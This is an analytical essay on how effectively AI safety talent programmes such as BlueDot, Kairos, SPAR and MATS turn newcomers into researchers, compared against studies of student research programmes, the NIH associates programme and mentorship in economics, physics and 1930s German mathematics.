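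The lottery had two parts because the university wanted to guarantee its strongest applicants a place. The highest-rated students drew lots among the three programmes, and most of the others drew lots between the online programme and no offer. The trial therefore directly compares only the online programme with no offer. To estimate the effects of the two residential programmes, Cohodes and colleagues had to combine two comparisons, residential against online and online against no offer, and assume that stronger and weaker applicants benefit about equally. They tested that assumption in several ways and found little evidence against it, but the largest effects in the table depend on it.

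| Offer | Any bachelor's degree within six years of high school | STEM degree within six years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 52% |
| Online | 81% | 55% |
| One week | 86% | 64% |
| Six weeks | 79% | 64% |

Chance could explain the online programme's three-point gain in STEM degrees and the six-week programme's two-point gain in degrees overall. The most surprising result is that the one-week programme did as well as the six-week one. These results measure the effect of being offered a place, and between 13% and 23% of students declined, so the effects on those who attended were probably a little larger.

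The programmes changed which college these students chose. Most would have gone to college anyway, as 88% of those without an offer did. An online offer raised enrolment at the most selective colleges by 9 percentage points, and a residential offer raised it by 13 to 16 points. An offer from the six-week programme raised the share of students applying to the host university from 32% to 78%, and offers from the other two programmes also more than doubled it. In surveys, students with offers had heard of more colleges, got more advice about applying and were less likely to apply to just one.

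To measure the effect of college choice, Cohodes and colleagues assigned each student the usual graduation rate of the college where they started. This gives the rise in graduation that would be expected if the programmes had changed only where students enrolled. The actual gain nearly matched the prediction for the online programme, exceeded it for the one-week programme, and was only about half of it for the six-week programme. The researchers did a similar calculation for STEM degrees, using the share of each college's degrees that are in STEM. The six-week and online programmes raised STEM degrees by more than college choice could explain. Better colleges therefore account for roughly all of the increase in graduates, but only part of the increase in STEM degrees.

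The trial provides little evidence that confidence drives these gains. Students with offers reported better study habits, but they were not detectably more confident than the others, even about maths. Just after the summer, 93% of students in both groups planned to take a STEM degree. Cohodes and colleagues conclude that the programmes helped students follow through on plans they already had. The survey evidence is weaker than the degree records, because about 65% of students without an offer answered the first survey, compared with 85 to 90% of the others, and because interest in STEM was already too high to rise much. Offers of the six-week and online programmes did make students more likely to say they wanted a career in science.

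For alignment, the closest equivalent to a college application is a fellowship application. A course might work largely by telling people which fellowships exist, persuading them that they have a chance and getting them to apply to several. But selective colleges have a fixed number of places, so each extra student from the summer programmes presumably displaced another applicant, and a course that coaches its graduates into fellowships would do the same. Encouragement also works better for people who can afford to act on it. Students who did not get subsidised school lunches gained more from the programmes than those who did.

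### How a BlueDot course works

Most people start with BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy*, a 25-hour course. It covers how artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most of what people can, might develop, what could go wrong and what people could do about it. Researchers and engineers can then take BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety*, a 30-hour course on safety techniques that requires a basic knowledge of how language models learn.

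Applicants in 2022 sent a CV or LinkedIn profile and described their experience and career plans. Software now checks applications against set criteria. Jones (2024) reports in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* that, for each applicant it accepted, BlueDot spent about £228 on LinkedIn adverts and £345 on Twitter adverts. It also advertised on three other sites but apparently didn't get anyone it wanted.

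Each unit of the course takes two or three hours of reading and writing, followed by a two-hour video call with about eight other participants and a facilitator. People can do one unit a week or one a day. In the calls, they might study different methods and teach them to each other. Participants told BlueDot that the discussions helped them understand the material and get to know people, and that having to turn up made them do the reading.

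Many participants still stop attending. In June 2024, about 67% attended the eighth session, 50% submitted a project and 28% submitted one that the judges considered high-quality. As attendance fell, some groups became too small and BlueDot had to break them up, which annoyed people who had got used to each other or had kept the hour free. The share who submitted projects was still much higher than in February 2023 (17%) and March 2024 (36%). Jones isn't sure why, but suspects that keeping people in the same group for their projects, giving them templates and having them set weekly goals helped.

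If the confidence account is right, the project should be the most valuable part of the course, because it is the only part in which participants do any research. Jones thought that participants learned knowledge very well but skills only adequately. Their sense of which research ideas are good mostly went from poor to okay. Some participants said that 20 hours was too short for a substantial project and wanted more help with the programming. BlueDot has since moved the project into a separate 30-hour sprint with a weekly mentor, which people apply for after the course. Those who do the sprint get better support, but people can now finish the course without having tried any research.

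BlueDot has also added something like the summer programmes' college counselling. Its staff look for promising participants during the course and introduce them to employers and to people who run fellowships. It offers grants of $20,000 to $200,000 to people who want to leave a job and move into the field. When BlueDot asked more than ten AI safety organisations what they needed, they mostly wanted people who could lead work independently and cared deeply about the risks. BlueDot says these organisations regard its introductory course as a strong signal of motivation. That signal might help a graduate get a job even if the course taught nothing, because employers find it hard to tell who is serious.

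### What became of the 2022 cohort

BlueDot has published one careful count of what its participants went on to do. BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* covers the second round of its alignment course, for which 450 people applied and 342 received offers. Staff judged from the application forms who was already working on AI safety. Two years later, they searched for everyone's LinkedIn profiles, websites and blog posts and sent out a survey. They found 123 people working roughly full-time on AI safety, who fall into three groups:

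| Position when they applied | People | Share of the 342 |
|---|---|---|
| Already working on AI safety | 18 | 5% |
| Wanted to, with tentative plans | 85 | 25% |
| Expressed no interest in such a career | 20 | 6% |
| Total in AI safety two years later | 123 | 36% |

The headline figure is 37%, although 123 out of 342 is 36%. It is a poor measure of the course's effect, since five-sixths of the 123 were already in the field or wanted to be. BlueDot based its estimate of the course's counterfactual effect on the remaining 20, who had planned a different career or done no career planning. Staff compared those plans with what the 20 had done since and read their survey answers. They concluded that "most of the 20" would not be working in AI safety without the course, but the end of the article gives the estimate as 20.

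Even 20 could be too high, because public interest in AI rose enormously between 2022 and 2024 and might have drawn some of these people in anyway. People who left a career plan off the form may also have been interested, especially since they had just volunteered for months of reading about alignment. The 342 people were those offered a place, not those who finished the course, and BlueDot admits that it can only guess how many attended regularly.

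But the estimate may be too low in another respect, because it assumes that all 85 people with tentative plans would have carried them out. In the summer trial, 93% of students planned a STEM degree, but only 52% of those without an offer had one six years after high school. Suppose that a fifth of the 85 would have given up without the course, and that half of the 20 would have entered the field without it. The course would then have added 27 people (17 from the first group and 10 from the second), or about 8% of those with offers. BlueDot also says that it helped the 85 find good jobs sooner, which has some value even if none of them needed the course to find those jobs.

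The course looks cheap under most of these assumptions. It cost roughly £440 per student, or about £150,000 in total. That is £1,200 for each of the 123 people, £7,500 for each of the 20, and just under £14,000 each if "most of the 20" meant only 11. The case for the course would be weak only if it changed almost nobody's career, which is possible given these figures.

BlueDot published no comparison group, so its figures can't show how much the course affected participants' careers. Jamie Bernardi, who helped run the 2022 course, later wrote that people take such courses because they are already interested, so the organisers will never know which later steps the course caused. This selection can be strong. According to *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective*, 90% of participants in that course, which ran the same summer, had already had some contact with effective altruism or AI safety,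 and 29% had already finished BlueDot's course or a similar reading group. Bernardi is too pessimistic, though. BlueDot turned down about 108 applicants in 2022, and its staff could have looked up their LinkedIn profiles too. If 25% of them were working in AI safety by 2024, the course would look much less important than if 3% were. Selection would make the course look more effective than it was, so a small gap between participants and rejected applicants would still suggest that the course had little effect.

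The newer figures are less informative than this one. BlueDot Impact now states on its home page that 25% of graduates "land impactful roles" within six months. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, criticises this figure because BlueDot doesn't define an impactful role, give the number of graduates or explain its method. She checked 17 programmes, including BlueDot, and none had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other group. The figure is also hard to reconcile with BlueDot's other claims. A quarter of its more than 10,000 trainees would be over 2,500 people, but BlueDot says that only a few thousand people work in the whole field and that hundreds of its trainees now work on "making AI go well". The 25% may cover only recent graduates or include many jobs outside AI safety, but BlueDot doesn't specify.

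### University groups

University groups cover much of the same material in person. They ranked first in the 2023 survey of influences, in which only five people named the online course that became BlueDot's. The comparison is unfair to the course because it was small in those years and some of the groups used its reading list.

*The case for AI safety capacity-building work* includes accounts by people who went through such groups. The author hand-picked people who now do work she considers important, so their accounts are good evidence of what a group can do for someone but can't be used to estimate how often groups have that effect.

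Adam Kaufman had thought from an early age that superintelligent AI would be frightening, but assumed it wouldn't arrive in his lifetime. At Harvard he joined a reading group run by the student AI safety team, and made most of his close friends there. He thinks he probably needed to be around clever people who planned to work on the problem to consider it seriously himself. At one of the team's retreats he talked to Buck Shlegeris, who runs the research organisation Redwood Research, and then applied to the MATS fellowship. He did the fellowship at Redwood, where he still works, and took time off from his degree.

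Max Nadeau had also worried about AI since high school, but didn't know anyone worked on the problem until he met the Harvard group. Through people he met there, he got into a workshop in California, where someone offered him a job as a teaching assistant at a programming bootcamp, with three weeks to learn the material. He stayed for six weeks instead of the three days he had expected.

At Oxford, Catherine Brewer befriended and often argued with members of the effective altruism group who cared about AI safety. One member told her to apply for a summer fellowship, which led to another fellowship and then a job in AI governance. She guesses that without these friends, this would have happened about six months later. Her claim is much more modest than Kaufman's and just as believable. Ryan Kidd, who now directs MATS, helped run the effective altruism group at the University of Queensland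 during his physics doctorate. He ranks it above every other influence, partly because it taught him to manage projects.

In these stories, the groups helped in many of the same ways as college counselling did in the summer trial. Members heard about programmes from people who had been through them, and friends told them to apply. They also met researchers who could hire them. Confidence also comes up, as when Gabriel Wu felt that the Harvard organisers believed in him, but usually together with a specific opportunity. Most of these people were already worried about AI or looking for a way to do good, and several were at universities whose students have plenty of opportunities. A group at a less famous university, far from any researchers, could offer friends and arguments about AI but fewer introductions to researchers.

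Donors have nonetheless decided that groups work. In 2025, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) made Kairos responsible for funding most university AI safety groups. Kairos's Pathfinder Fellowship gives organisers money and a mentor. Kairos (2026) reports that it now supports more than 100 organisers a semester, up from 15, and that Coefficient Giving has committed $50 million over two years to Kairos's programmes as a whole.

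The published evidence behind this growth is thin. In what it calls a shallow retrospective, Kairos identified around 80 people who had gone from its programmes into full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations. An AI agent searched for past participants, and staff checked each result by hand. Kairos believes it deserves most of the credit for a large fraction of these moves. It bases this on before-and-after surveys and on the fact that many of the people had been in no other programme. But it doesn't say how many participants it searched for, or how many of the 80 came from Pathfinder rather than the much larger SPAR. The search also used Kairos's own records, which probably list the students who organise groups but not those who attend them, so it probably missed most of the people the groups are for.

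Kairos has also come to think that short in-person workshops of about 30 people are the best way to get someone who already knows about AI safety to start working on it full-time. It has published no comparison to support this. The idea is at least plausible, since one week on campus increased STEM degrees as much as six weeks did.

Kairos is unusually well placed to test its groups because it can see who applies to SPAR, which received 6,000 applications in its latest round. It plans to start groups at more top universities but can't start them all at once. It could list 40 universities that are ready for a group, draw lots to decide which 20 go first, and count how many students from each set have applied to SPAR a year later. If 200 students had applied from the first 20 universities and 190 from the others, the groups would mostly be gathering people who would have applied anyway.

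## First research experience

After some reading and discussion, newcomers usually try doing research. The people who run research programmes for beginners want to teach skills, but they also hope that early experience will make participants more likely to choose research as a career. Science departments have had the same hope for decades, and researchers have followed thousands of their students to test it. Anyone planning a programme also needs to know how much research experience is enough, since a mentor who spends a year with one student could have spent a month with each of twelve.

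### What undergraduates gain

For a long time, studies had established little more than that students enjoy research. *Undergraduate research experiences* (Linn, Palmer and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 60 studies from the previous five years. More than half relied entirely on surveys or interviews in which students described their own progress. Only four directly measured what students could do or what they understood. The few studies that tracked understanding found little or no gain after a year in a laboratory.

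The students' own accounts suggest why. In their first year they mostly set up and ran experiments, and spent little effort working out what the results meant. Many had expected something like a college practical, with a set procedure and a known answer, and were surprised by how often real research failed. Those who stayed for more than a year often went on to interpret findings and come up with their own questions.

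In two large national surveys, students who had done research were 14 to 17% more likely to stay in science. Linn and colleagues were not convinced that the research was the reason. Programmes often pick students who already intend to stay, and a student who has decided on a doctorate may join a laboratory mainly to get a letter of recommendation.

The National Academies also concluded in 2017 that few of the claimed benefits of undergraduate research are well documented. One study in their review, Schultz and colleagues (2011), followed students who all wanted a biomedical career at the start. Joining a research programme did not increase their interest, but it seemed to stop it from fading. Students who did research without belonging to any programme also kept their interest better than students whose programme included no hands-on research. The research itself therefore seems to help more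 than the workshops and advice that come with it.

### Ten hours a week for two terms

Paul Hernandez and colleagues followed students from underrepresented groups for ten years to find out how much research experience they needed to persist in science. They compared students who did research with similar students who did none. In the summary published with their data, *Data from: Undergraduate research experiences broaden diversity in the scientific workforce* (2017), they report that students who did research were more likely to persist only if they worked with a faculty mentor for at least ten hours a week over two or more terms or summers.

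Hernandez (2017) gave the high-intensity group's results as odds in a talk, *Measuring Motivational and Other Psychological Factors in UREs*, before the paper came out. Odds here are the number of students who succeed for each one who does not. The table converts them into percentages, so odds of 4.35 to 1 become a success rate of 81%.

| Outcome | No research | Ten or more hours a week for two or more terms | Gain | Odds ratio |
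|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science degree | 81% | 97% | 16 points | 8.6 |
| Place on a graduate programme | about 20% | about 50% | 30 points | 4.2 |
| Training for or working in science six years after graduating | about 20% | just under 50% | nearly 30 points | 3.5 |

The largest odds ratio, 8.6 for getting a science degree, goes with the smallest gain because four-fifths of the comparison students also got one. Research therefore could not have made a degree eight or nine times as likely. The gains in graduate places and careers are much more impressive, if research caused them.

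There is good reason to doubt that the extra time in research caused all of these gains. Matching can make students alike at the start of a study, but it doesn't account for what happens to them afterwards. Students who find their first term in a laboratory dull tend to leave, and those who have to earn their rent may not have ten hours a week for research. The students who reach the threshold are therefore partly those who liked research and could afford to continue, and they would probably have done better than the rest even if the second term had taught them nothing.

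Members of the same team have now followed these students for 20 years. *Broadening participation* (Woodcock, Aguilar and colleagues, 2026) compares everyone who took part in two programmes funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), regardless of how many hours they put in, with matched students who did not take part. Both programmes provided mentored research, money, conference trips and help with graduate applications. In the larger one, RISE, 20% of participants had earned a PhD by 2025, compared with 10% of their matches. In MARC, which took honours students, the figures were 34% and 15%, although each group had fewer than 70 students.

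Taking grades and career intentions into account reduced the odds ratio only slightly, from 2.3 to 2.1. (The paper mistakenly translates 2.1 into a 67% likelihood of finishing a PhD, when only about 22% of all participants finished one.) Woodcock and colleagues may have made the programmes look more effective than they were by leaving out 131 comparison students who had support from other sources. This let them compare students in a programme with students who had no support, but students who find other funding are probably more determined than average, so excluding them would make the comparison group look less successful.

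If the ten-point gain in RISE is real, the programme produced one additional PhD for every ten students who took part. A RISE grant was typically about $600,000 a year for some 30 students, or $20,000 each, so an additional PhD cost around $200,000 for each year the students spent in the programme. BlueDot spends much less on each course graduate who changes career, but a PhD is a much later and more demanding milestone.

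### Summers and first-year courses

Many students first do research in a summer program. The US National Science Foundation pays universities and field stations to take ten undergraduates at a time for ten weeks, mostly from colleges that offer few chances to do research. Alan Wilson and colleagues (2018) compared 88 students who had won places at five such sites in ecology and field biology with 88 demographically similar applicants who had not. According to the University of Washington, one of the universities involved, participants were 48% more likely than the other applicants to pursue a doctorate in science or engineering.

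The release gives only this ratio, which could describe a rise from 20% to 30% or one from 50% to 74%. Everyone in the comparison had at least wanted a place enough to apply, which isn't true of most student studies. But the sites chose the 88 participants over the other applicants, presumably for their grades, essays and references, and matching the groups on demographics does not correct for that selection. With groups this small, chance could also explain much of the difference.

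Another way to account for reviewers' judgement is to compare participants with people who were offered a place and declined. *Think 500, not 50! A scalable approach to student success in STEM* does this for the Meyerhoff Scholars, a programme for science students at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. It reports that scholars were twice as likely to earn a science or engineering degree as students who declined, and more than five times as likely to enrol in and complete graduate study. Reviewers had approved both groups, but the students chose whether to join, so the groups may have had different career plans. Someone who declined may have decided on medicine, for example.

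Research can reach far more people if it replaces an ordinary laboratory class, as in the sequence of three first-year courses at the University of Texas at Austin. In the supplement to *Early Engagement in Course-based Research Increases Graduation Rates*, Rodenbusch, Hernandez and colleagues give results both for students who took all three and for those who stopped earlier. Their odds work out roughly as follows for an otherwise average student:

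| Research courses taken | Science or engineering degree | Any degree within six years |
|---|---|---|
| None (matched students) | 71% | 66% |
| One | 63% | 55% |
| Two | 77% | 68% |
| Three | 94% | 83% |

Only the students who took three courses had results that differed from their matched students' by more than chance could explain. This could mean that research has little effect until the third course, or that the courses sort students, with the least committed leaving after one term and the most committed staying to the end. If each term of research helped a little, students who took one course should have done slightly better than their matches, but they seem, if anything, to have done worse.

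A university deciding whether to offer these courses needs to know what happens to everyone who starts. Suppose half of the students who start take all three courses, a quarter take two and a quarter take only one. About 82% would earn a science or engineering degree, which is 11 points more than the matched students, not 23. UT Austin's *Hands-On Science Courses Boost Graduation Rates and STEM Retention* claims three extra science and engineering degrees for every ten participants, which is too high even for those who take all three courses.

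Even the smaller gain would be good value. UT Austin's *Undergraduate Experiences in Freshman Research Initiative Deliver Lasting Benefits* puts the cost at about $1,000 more per student than a traditional laboratory course. With a gain of 11 points, that is about $9,000 for each extra graduate in science or engineering. *Faculty curriculum development to open the gates to STEM*, a matched study from 2026, found that students who took other first-year research courses were more likely to still be in science after one year, and that the difference was larger after two. These students may also have chosen whether to take part, and the researchers had to reconstruct a comparison group afterwards.

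In all of this work the students largely decided how long to stay, so the effects of length and enthusiasm are hard to separate. They are easier to separate in a programme at California State University, Long Beach, which set the length itself. *How Does the Duration of an Undergraduate Research Training Program* (Vu, Arruda and colleagues, 2026) compared 53 students on a two-year version with 64 on a one-year version with similar mentoring, money and classes. The second year clearly increased publication, with 26% of the two-year students publishing something against 10% of the one-year students. The two-year students also rated their research skills a little higher. But fewer of them went on to a doctoral programme (26% against 36%), though that difference could easily be chance.

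The one-year version was meant for students who came to research late, but selectors looked for applicants who had already done some, so "one year" understates their experience. Even so, there is little sign here that the second year recruited more future scientists. Similarly, in the summer trial described in the last section, one week on campus had as much effect on science degrees as six. Time seems to matter most for finishing something. Its effect on whether people stay is much less certain than the ten-hour threshold suggests.

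### Doctors and the draft

The best evidence that early research can change a career comes from doctors, and exists because of the Vietnam War. From 1953 the NIH brought recent medical graduates to its campus in Bethesda, Maryland, to do research under its scientists for two or three years. They joined as officers of the US Public Health Service, which counted as military service. In the late 1960s the armed forces were drafting about 6,000 of the 9,000 doctors who graduated each year, and a place at the NIH became one of the most attractive ways to serve. In the year after the 1973 peace accords, which effectively ended the draft, the NIH could not fill its places.

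Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness (2019), in *Long-Term Effects from Early Exposure to Research*, studied 3,075 men who applied to the programme between 1965 and 1975, passed a first screening and went to Bethesda for interviews. Of these, 1,929 attended the programme and 1,146 did not. The records of the unsuccessful applicants were thought to be lost until the NIH's archivist found boxes of their index cards in 2015. The team pieced together each man's career from licensing records, faculty lists, publications, patents and grants.

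Those who attended were more likely to start out in academic medicine and less likely to give up research later for purely clinical work. They also published more, attracted more citations and won more grants. In a revised version, Azoulay and colleagues found that participants were twice as likely to choose a research-focused position and went on to mentor more trainees who became successful researchers. The experience also shaped what they worked on. Laboratories and patients' rooms at the NIH were on the same floors, and former participants kept moving between laboratory and clinical work in their later research.

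This evidence is stronger than most of the student studies for several reasons. The draft brought in many doctors who would not otherwise have considered research, so applying was a weaker sign of scientific ambition than a biology student's application to a laboratory. Anthony Fauci, who later ran the NIH's institute for infectious diseases, said he went because he had no choice, and that without the programme he would probably have been practising medicine in Manhattan. The unsuccessful applicants had passed the same screening, and only one of them seems to have served in the Vietnam theatre, so the war can hardly explain why they did less research. The team also lost track of only 13 people over careers of 30 years or more, whereas student studies often end at graduation or depend on who answers a survey.

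Selectors also had little evidence to judge applicants by. Most applicants had never published anything, and Donald Fredrickson, who helped to choose them and later directed the NIH, called it extremely difficult to tell who would become a scientist. Harold Varmus, another participant, thought he got his place because his interviewer liked that he had studied literature. The more arbitrary such decisions were, the closer the comparison comes to a lottery.

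Attendance was still not random. About 45% of those who attended had already published, against 33% of the others. (The paper's text reverses these percentages, but only this order fits its overall figure.) Those who attended had also applied to more of the NIH's institutes, 3.9 on average compared with 2.9, which may mean they were keener. Azoulay and colleagues weighted the comparison group to resemble the participants on recorded traits, but an interviewer may have noticed a candidate's curiosity without writing it down. Selection probably explains some of the doubling, though it would be surprising if it explained all of it.

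An earlier evaluation by Khot and colleagues used a worse comparison group, a random sample of medical school faculty. It found that former participants were three times as likely to become deans. But places in the programme were among the most competitive in American medicine, so participants would have outdone the average professor anyway. Since everyone in the sample already had an academic job, the comparison also could not show whether the programme had turned would-be clinicians into researchers.

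The NIH study is encouraging for alignment mainly because its participants resembled a software engineer who is curious about alignment but could easily stay in industry. They were very able, had most of the necessary training and had a well-paid alternative. But they also got far more than any alignment programme offers a newcomer. They spent two or three years at what was probably the best place in the world to learn medical research, with evening courses, plentiful money and brilliant colleagues whom the draft had gathered there.

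### Finding out that research does not suit you

Some people who try research discover that they don't want to do it, and it is much better to find out after three months than after three years of a doctorate. According to the National Academies, former students told researchers that their projects let them test whether they fitted the profession. Linn and colleagues describe interviews with students who used the experience to decide whether a scientist's work matched their values and goals. Some of the Texas students who stopped after one research course may also have discovered that they didn't want to do research, although we can't tell from the figures.

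A first project that discourages some people makes it harder for funders to judge a programme by its conversion rate, the share of entrants who become researchers. Suppose 100 people are about to leave their jobs to retrain, and 30 of them would give up after two years. All of them first do a part-time project, after which 20 of the 30 decide not to retrain, as do 5 of the 70 who would have stayed. Of the 75 who go ahead, 65 become researchers, so the conversion rate rises from 70% to 87% while the number of researchers falls from 70 to 65. The project also spares 20 people two wasted years each and saves the mentoring and grants they would have used. Whether that is a good trade depends on how scarce good researchers are compared with supervisors and money, which the conversion rate doesn't measure.

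A project is also a fair test of whether research suits someone only if it resembles the job. Linn and colleagues cite evidence that taking part on and off can be a bad experience, and that students who get no direction are likely to turn away from science. Someone whose mentor disappears for a month learns very little about whether research suits her, but may draw a conclusion anyway. One alumnus of the MATS fellowship reported leaving with the feeling that they had no place in the AI safety community, and wondered whether this was "maybe a realization for the better". An outsider can't tell whether the programme spared that person a mistake or caused one. Programmes could learn more by asking people who leave what they disliked, and a year later whether they are glad they stopped.

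### From SPAR to MATS

Alignment programmes differ greatly in how much research they include. The table compares some of them with the programmes from other sciences, counting a full-time week as 40 hours and a university term as 15 weeks.

| Programme | Schedule | Approximate hours |
|---|---|---|
| BlueDot's project sprint | 30 hours in all | 30 |
| SPAR | Three months at 5 to 20 hours a week | 65 to 260 |
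| Threshold in the ten-year student study | Two terms at 10 hours a week | 300 |
| US summer research programme | Ten weeks, full-time | 400 |
| MATS | Ten weeks, full-time | 400 |
| MATS with an extension | A further 6 to 12 months | 1,400 to 2,500 |
| NIH programme for doctors | Two to three years | 4,000 to 6,000 |

By this count, even SPAR's maximum hours fall below the student threshold, while ten weeks of MATS exceed it. But the hours are not quite equivalent, because a biology student may spend weeks learning to keep cells alive, while someone who can program can run a small experiment on a language model in an afternoon. Many newcomers to alignment also have a PhD or years of engineering experience. The doctors' hours are an upper limit, since many of them split their time between the laboratory and patients.

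A SPAR participant has to fit the project around a degree or a job. Five hours a week might mean two evenings. Even at ten hours a week, the project gets only about 130 hours, or little more than three full-time weeks, for reading earlier work, learning the mentor's tools, running experiments and writing them up. If exams take up two weeks and a bug takes another two, a newcomer loses nearly a third of that time. Teams in AI Safety Camp start with a project already chosen, so they don't spend the first few weeks looking for a question, and teammates can divide the reading, programming and writing.

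MATS is different because fellows do little else. In the 2022 and 2023 rounds, they worked from a shared office, did research, met with their mentors, went to seminars, wrote a research proposal and prepared a five-minute talk. One said it had been amazing to concentrate on work for two months without thinking about food or logistics. Another complained that the proposal and the talk took quite a bit of time away from research. Most current fellows stay on for an extension, so for them the first ten weeks are more like a trial period.

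### What MATS alumni reported

In 2024 MATS surveyed people from its first four programmes, which ran from the winter of 2021–22 to the summer of 2023. It received 72 replies, a response rate of 46%. Of the respondents, 78% said they were working on alignment; 49% had a job or internship in alignment or the related work of keeping AI systems under control, and 29% were doing research independently. The independent researchers may include both people with generous grants and people between jobs.

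The response rate was 46%, so about 85 people did not reply. The true share working on alignment could be anywhere from 36%, if none of them were, to 90%, if all of them were. People who are doing well are usually more willing to answer such a survey, so the true share is probably below 78%. The figures also date from when the programme and the field were much smaller, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

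The answers about publications are more useful, because they concern something participants had produced. During or after the programme, 68% had published alignment research, most often a post on LessWrong. 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have existed without MATS, but this category is broad because "possibly" is such a weak claim. 82% said their peers had provided a significant part of the programme's value or more, and 72% said the same of mentorship. One participant wrote that the skills and the workshop paper from MATS had led directly to an alignment job.

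One participant thought they would have improved more as an engineer by staying in their old job, where the technical problems were harder. Another said that without MATS they probably would not have gone into technical research at all, and was unsure whether that was a good thing. These comments suggest that moving someone into research is not always an improvement.

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025, this time asking how the programme had helped them, and got 123 replies, mostly from more recent rounds. The most common answer was better research or technical skill (32 people), followed by a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from their mentor (21). MATS's commentary ranks connections and the résumé first, above skill, which doesn't match the counts.

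The commentary still has a point. Alumni named résumés, connections and references a total of 75 times, more than twice as often as skill, and all three help other people notice or trust a candidate. If this is right, fellowships partly help participants win jobs that would otherwise have gone to someone else, much as the summer programmes helped students get into selective colleges. The 32 alumni who mentioned skill are a better sign for the field, because extra skill can increase the amount of good research. But alumni can hardly know which of these factors persuaded an employer, and those who never found a job in the field were probably less likely to reply.

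In the 2025 survey, 79% of respondents from the fourth to sixth rounds had published since joining MATS, compared with 73% from the seventh round and only 36% from the eighth, the most recent. Blank answers counted as no, and each group had only 30 to 43 people. Still, many people evidently publish a year or more after they start, so a programme that counts papers on the last day will miss much of what it produced.

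### Length, ownership and a finished result

The evidence doesn't support a single ideal project length. A short project is enough for people to find out whether they like research, and may be enough to change their career direction, but it is rarely enough for a publication. Programmes could therefore start with a project of a month or two and offer more time to people who want to continue and are making progress, as MATS does with its extension. This would avoid committing a mentor for a year to someone who would prefer other work.

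The evidence is weaker for ownership, the feeling among participants that a project is theirs. The National Academies mention survey work by Hanauer and Dolan that supports a link between ownership and staying in science, but students may feel more ownership of a project because it is going well. The biochemist Christian Anfinsen, a Nobel laureate who worked at the NIH in the programme's early years, thought it important that the young doctors chose their own problems and did not become servants of their supervisor's research. But they had two or three years, and someone with 130 hours would spend most of that time looking for a good problem. For a short project, the sensible compromise is for the mentor to choose the question and leave the newcomer a real decision within it, such as which explanation of a surprising result to test first.

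A finished result has the clearest practical value, because a newcomer without a record needs something to show employers. In alignment, it doesn't have to be a journal article. A careful post reporting that a method failed can show how someone thinks, and it takes weeks to write up, while a paper might take months. Many people on BlueDot's courses never hand in a project, so mentors should pick questions that a beginner can answer even if the first experiment goes wrong, and keep the last few weeks for writing.

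Programmes could also test whether more time helps. The Texas and Hernandez studies could not settle this because students chose how long to stay. Suppose 200 SPAR participants had finished a project and wanted to continue, but SPAR could fund only 100 of them for another three months. It could choose the 100 by lottery. If 40% of those who got the extra time were doing paid alignment research a year later, compared with 25% of the rest, the difference would be unlikely to come from chance, or from enthusiasm, since all 200 had asked to continue.

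## Mentorship

A mentor is an experienced researcher who guides a newcomer's work and takes some responsibility for the result. A doctoral student's mentor is their adviser or supervisor, while in an alignment fellowship the mentor is usually a working researcher who gives each fellow a few hours a week. In a summer 2023 survey of MATS fellows, 61% said at least half of the programme's value came from their mentor. The following winter, 38% named mentorship as the most valuable part, and half of the others named their peers.

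These answers don't show what the mentors did that helped so much. A mentor can teach technique, show a newcomer which problems are worth working on, encourage them, introduce them to other researchers and write a reference that employers trust. Some of this may not need a senior scientist, although some does. Because the field is short of supervisors, a programme could use its mentors' time much better if it knew which tasks need one.

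### Good students choose good mentors

Successful scientists tend to have successful students, but that could be because able students seek them out. Angrist and Diederichs (2025), in *Dissertation Paths*, tried to separate this from the adviser's effect, using records of about 8,000 people who earned economics doctorates at eight elite American universities. They counted each graduate's articles in 137 leading journals over the six years after the degree. The average was 1.5, and about half had none.

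Students published 0.12 more articles (7%) for each additional article their advisers had averaged in the previous five years. The output of the advisers' earlier students was a better predictor. Students published 0.43 more articles (26%) for each additional article those earlier students had averaged. An adviser whose earlier students published a lot may be a good teacher, or may just get to choose first from each year's new students.

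Angrist and Diederichs therefore compared whole universities over time. If Princeton's best students all choose one professor, he will look like a great adviser, but Princeton's average won't change. The average should rise only if better advisers improve their students or attract better applicants to the university. In this comparison, each additional article by the advisers was still associated with about 0.16 more articles per student, but the success of the advisers' earlier students no longer clearly mattered. When advisers with outstanding former students moved to a new university, the graduates there showed little sign of publishing more. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect, but they are a reason to be cautious about judging mentors by their former students.

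The adviser seems to matter more in physics than in economics. Kikuchi and Nakajima (2017), in *Evaluating Professor Value-added*, used professor turnover at a leading graduate programme to separate the adviser's effect from students' choice of adviser. A professor one standard deviation better than average raised a student's research achievement by 0.54 standard deviations. If achievement follows a bell curve, that would move an average student ahead of about 70% of their peers. Perhaps the effect is larger because physics students more often work in their adviser's research group.

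The best evidence on mentorship comes from Nazi Germany. In April 1933 the new government passed a law expelling Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which included most university professors. By the end of 1934, 41 of 224 mathematics professors had lost their posts. Those 41 had produced nearly half of the profession's work in leading journals, weighted by citations. Göttingen lost 10 of its 17 professors and Berlin 5 of 13, while many departments lost nobody. Most of those expelled soon emigrated and could not keep supervising from abroad. Replacing them took years, partly because the German states did not want to pay a new professor's salary on top of the old one's pension.

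In *Quality Matters*, Waldinger (2010) used the expulsions to study 690 people who earned mathematics doctorates in Germany between 1923 and 1938. He measured a department's quality by how often other mathematicians cited its professors' work, and compared students in departments that suddenly got worse with students elsewhere. Average quality rose in ten departments because the professors they lost had published less than their colleagues, which helped him separate the effect of quality from that of the number of professors. The table shows how a one-standard-deviation increase in department quality affected students.

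| Outcome | All students | Gain from a better department |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24% | 13 points |
| Became a full professor | 19% | 10 points |
| Had any lifetime citations | 30% | 16 points |
| Number of lifetime citations | 11 | 6.3 |

These effects are large, and the students' own talent can hardly explain them. Those who finished in 1938 had typically entered university in 1930, when they could not have known which departments would lose their staff. But the effects may not come only from losing a supervisor, because a student at Göttingen also lost the lectures, the seminars and most of the people who might have read a draft. Times Higher Education's *A lesson from history* (2010) reports that the students whose careers suffered most had been working under highly cited professors, which points to the influence of individual supervisors. Even so,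 losing any supervisor halfway through a thesis would do some damage.

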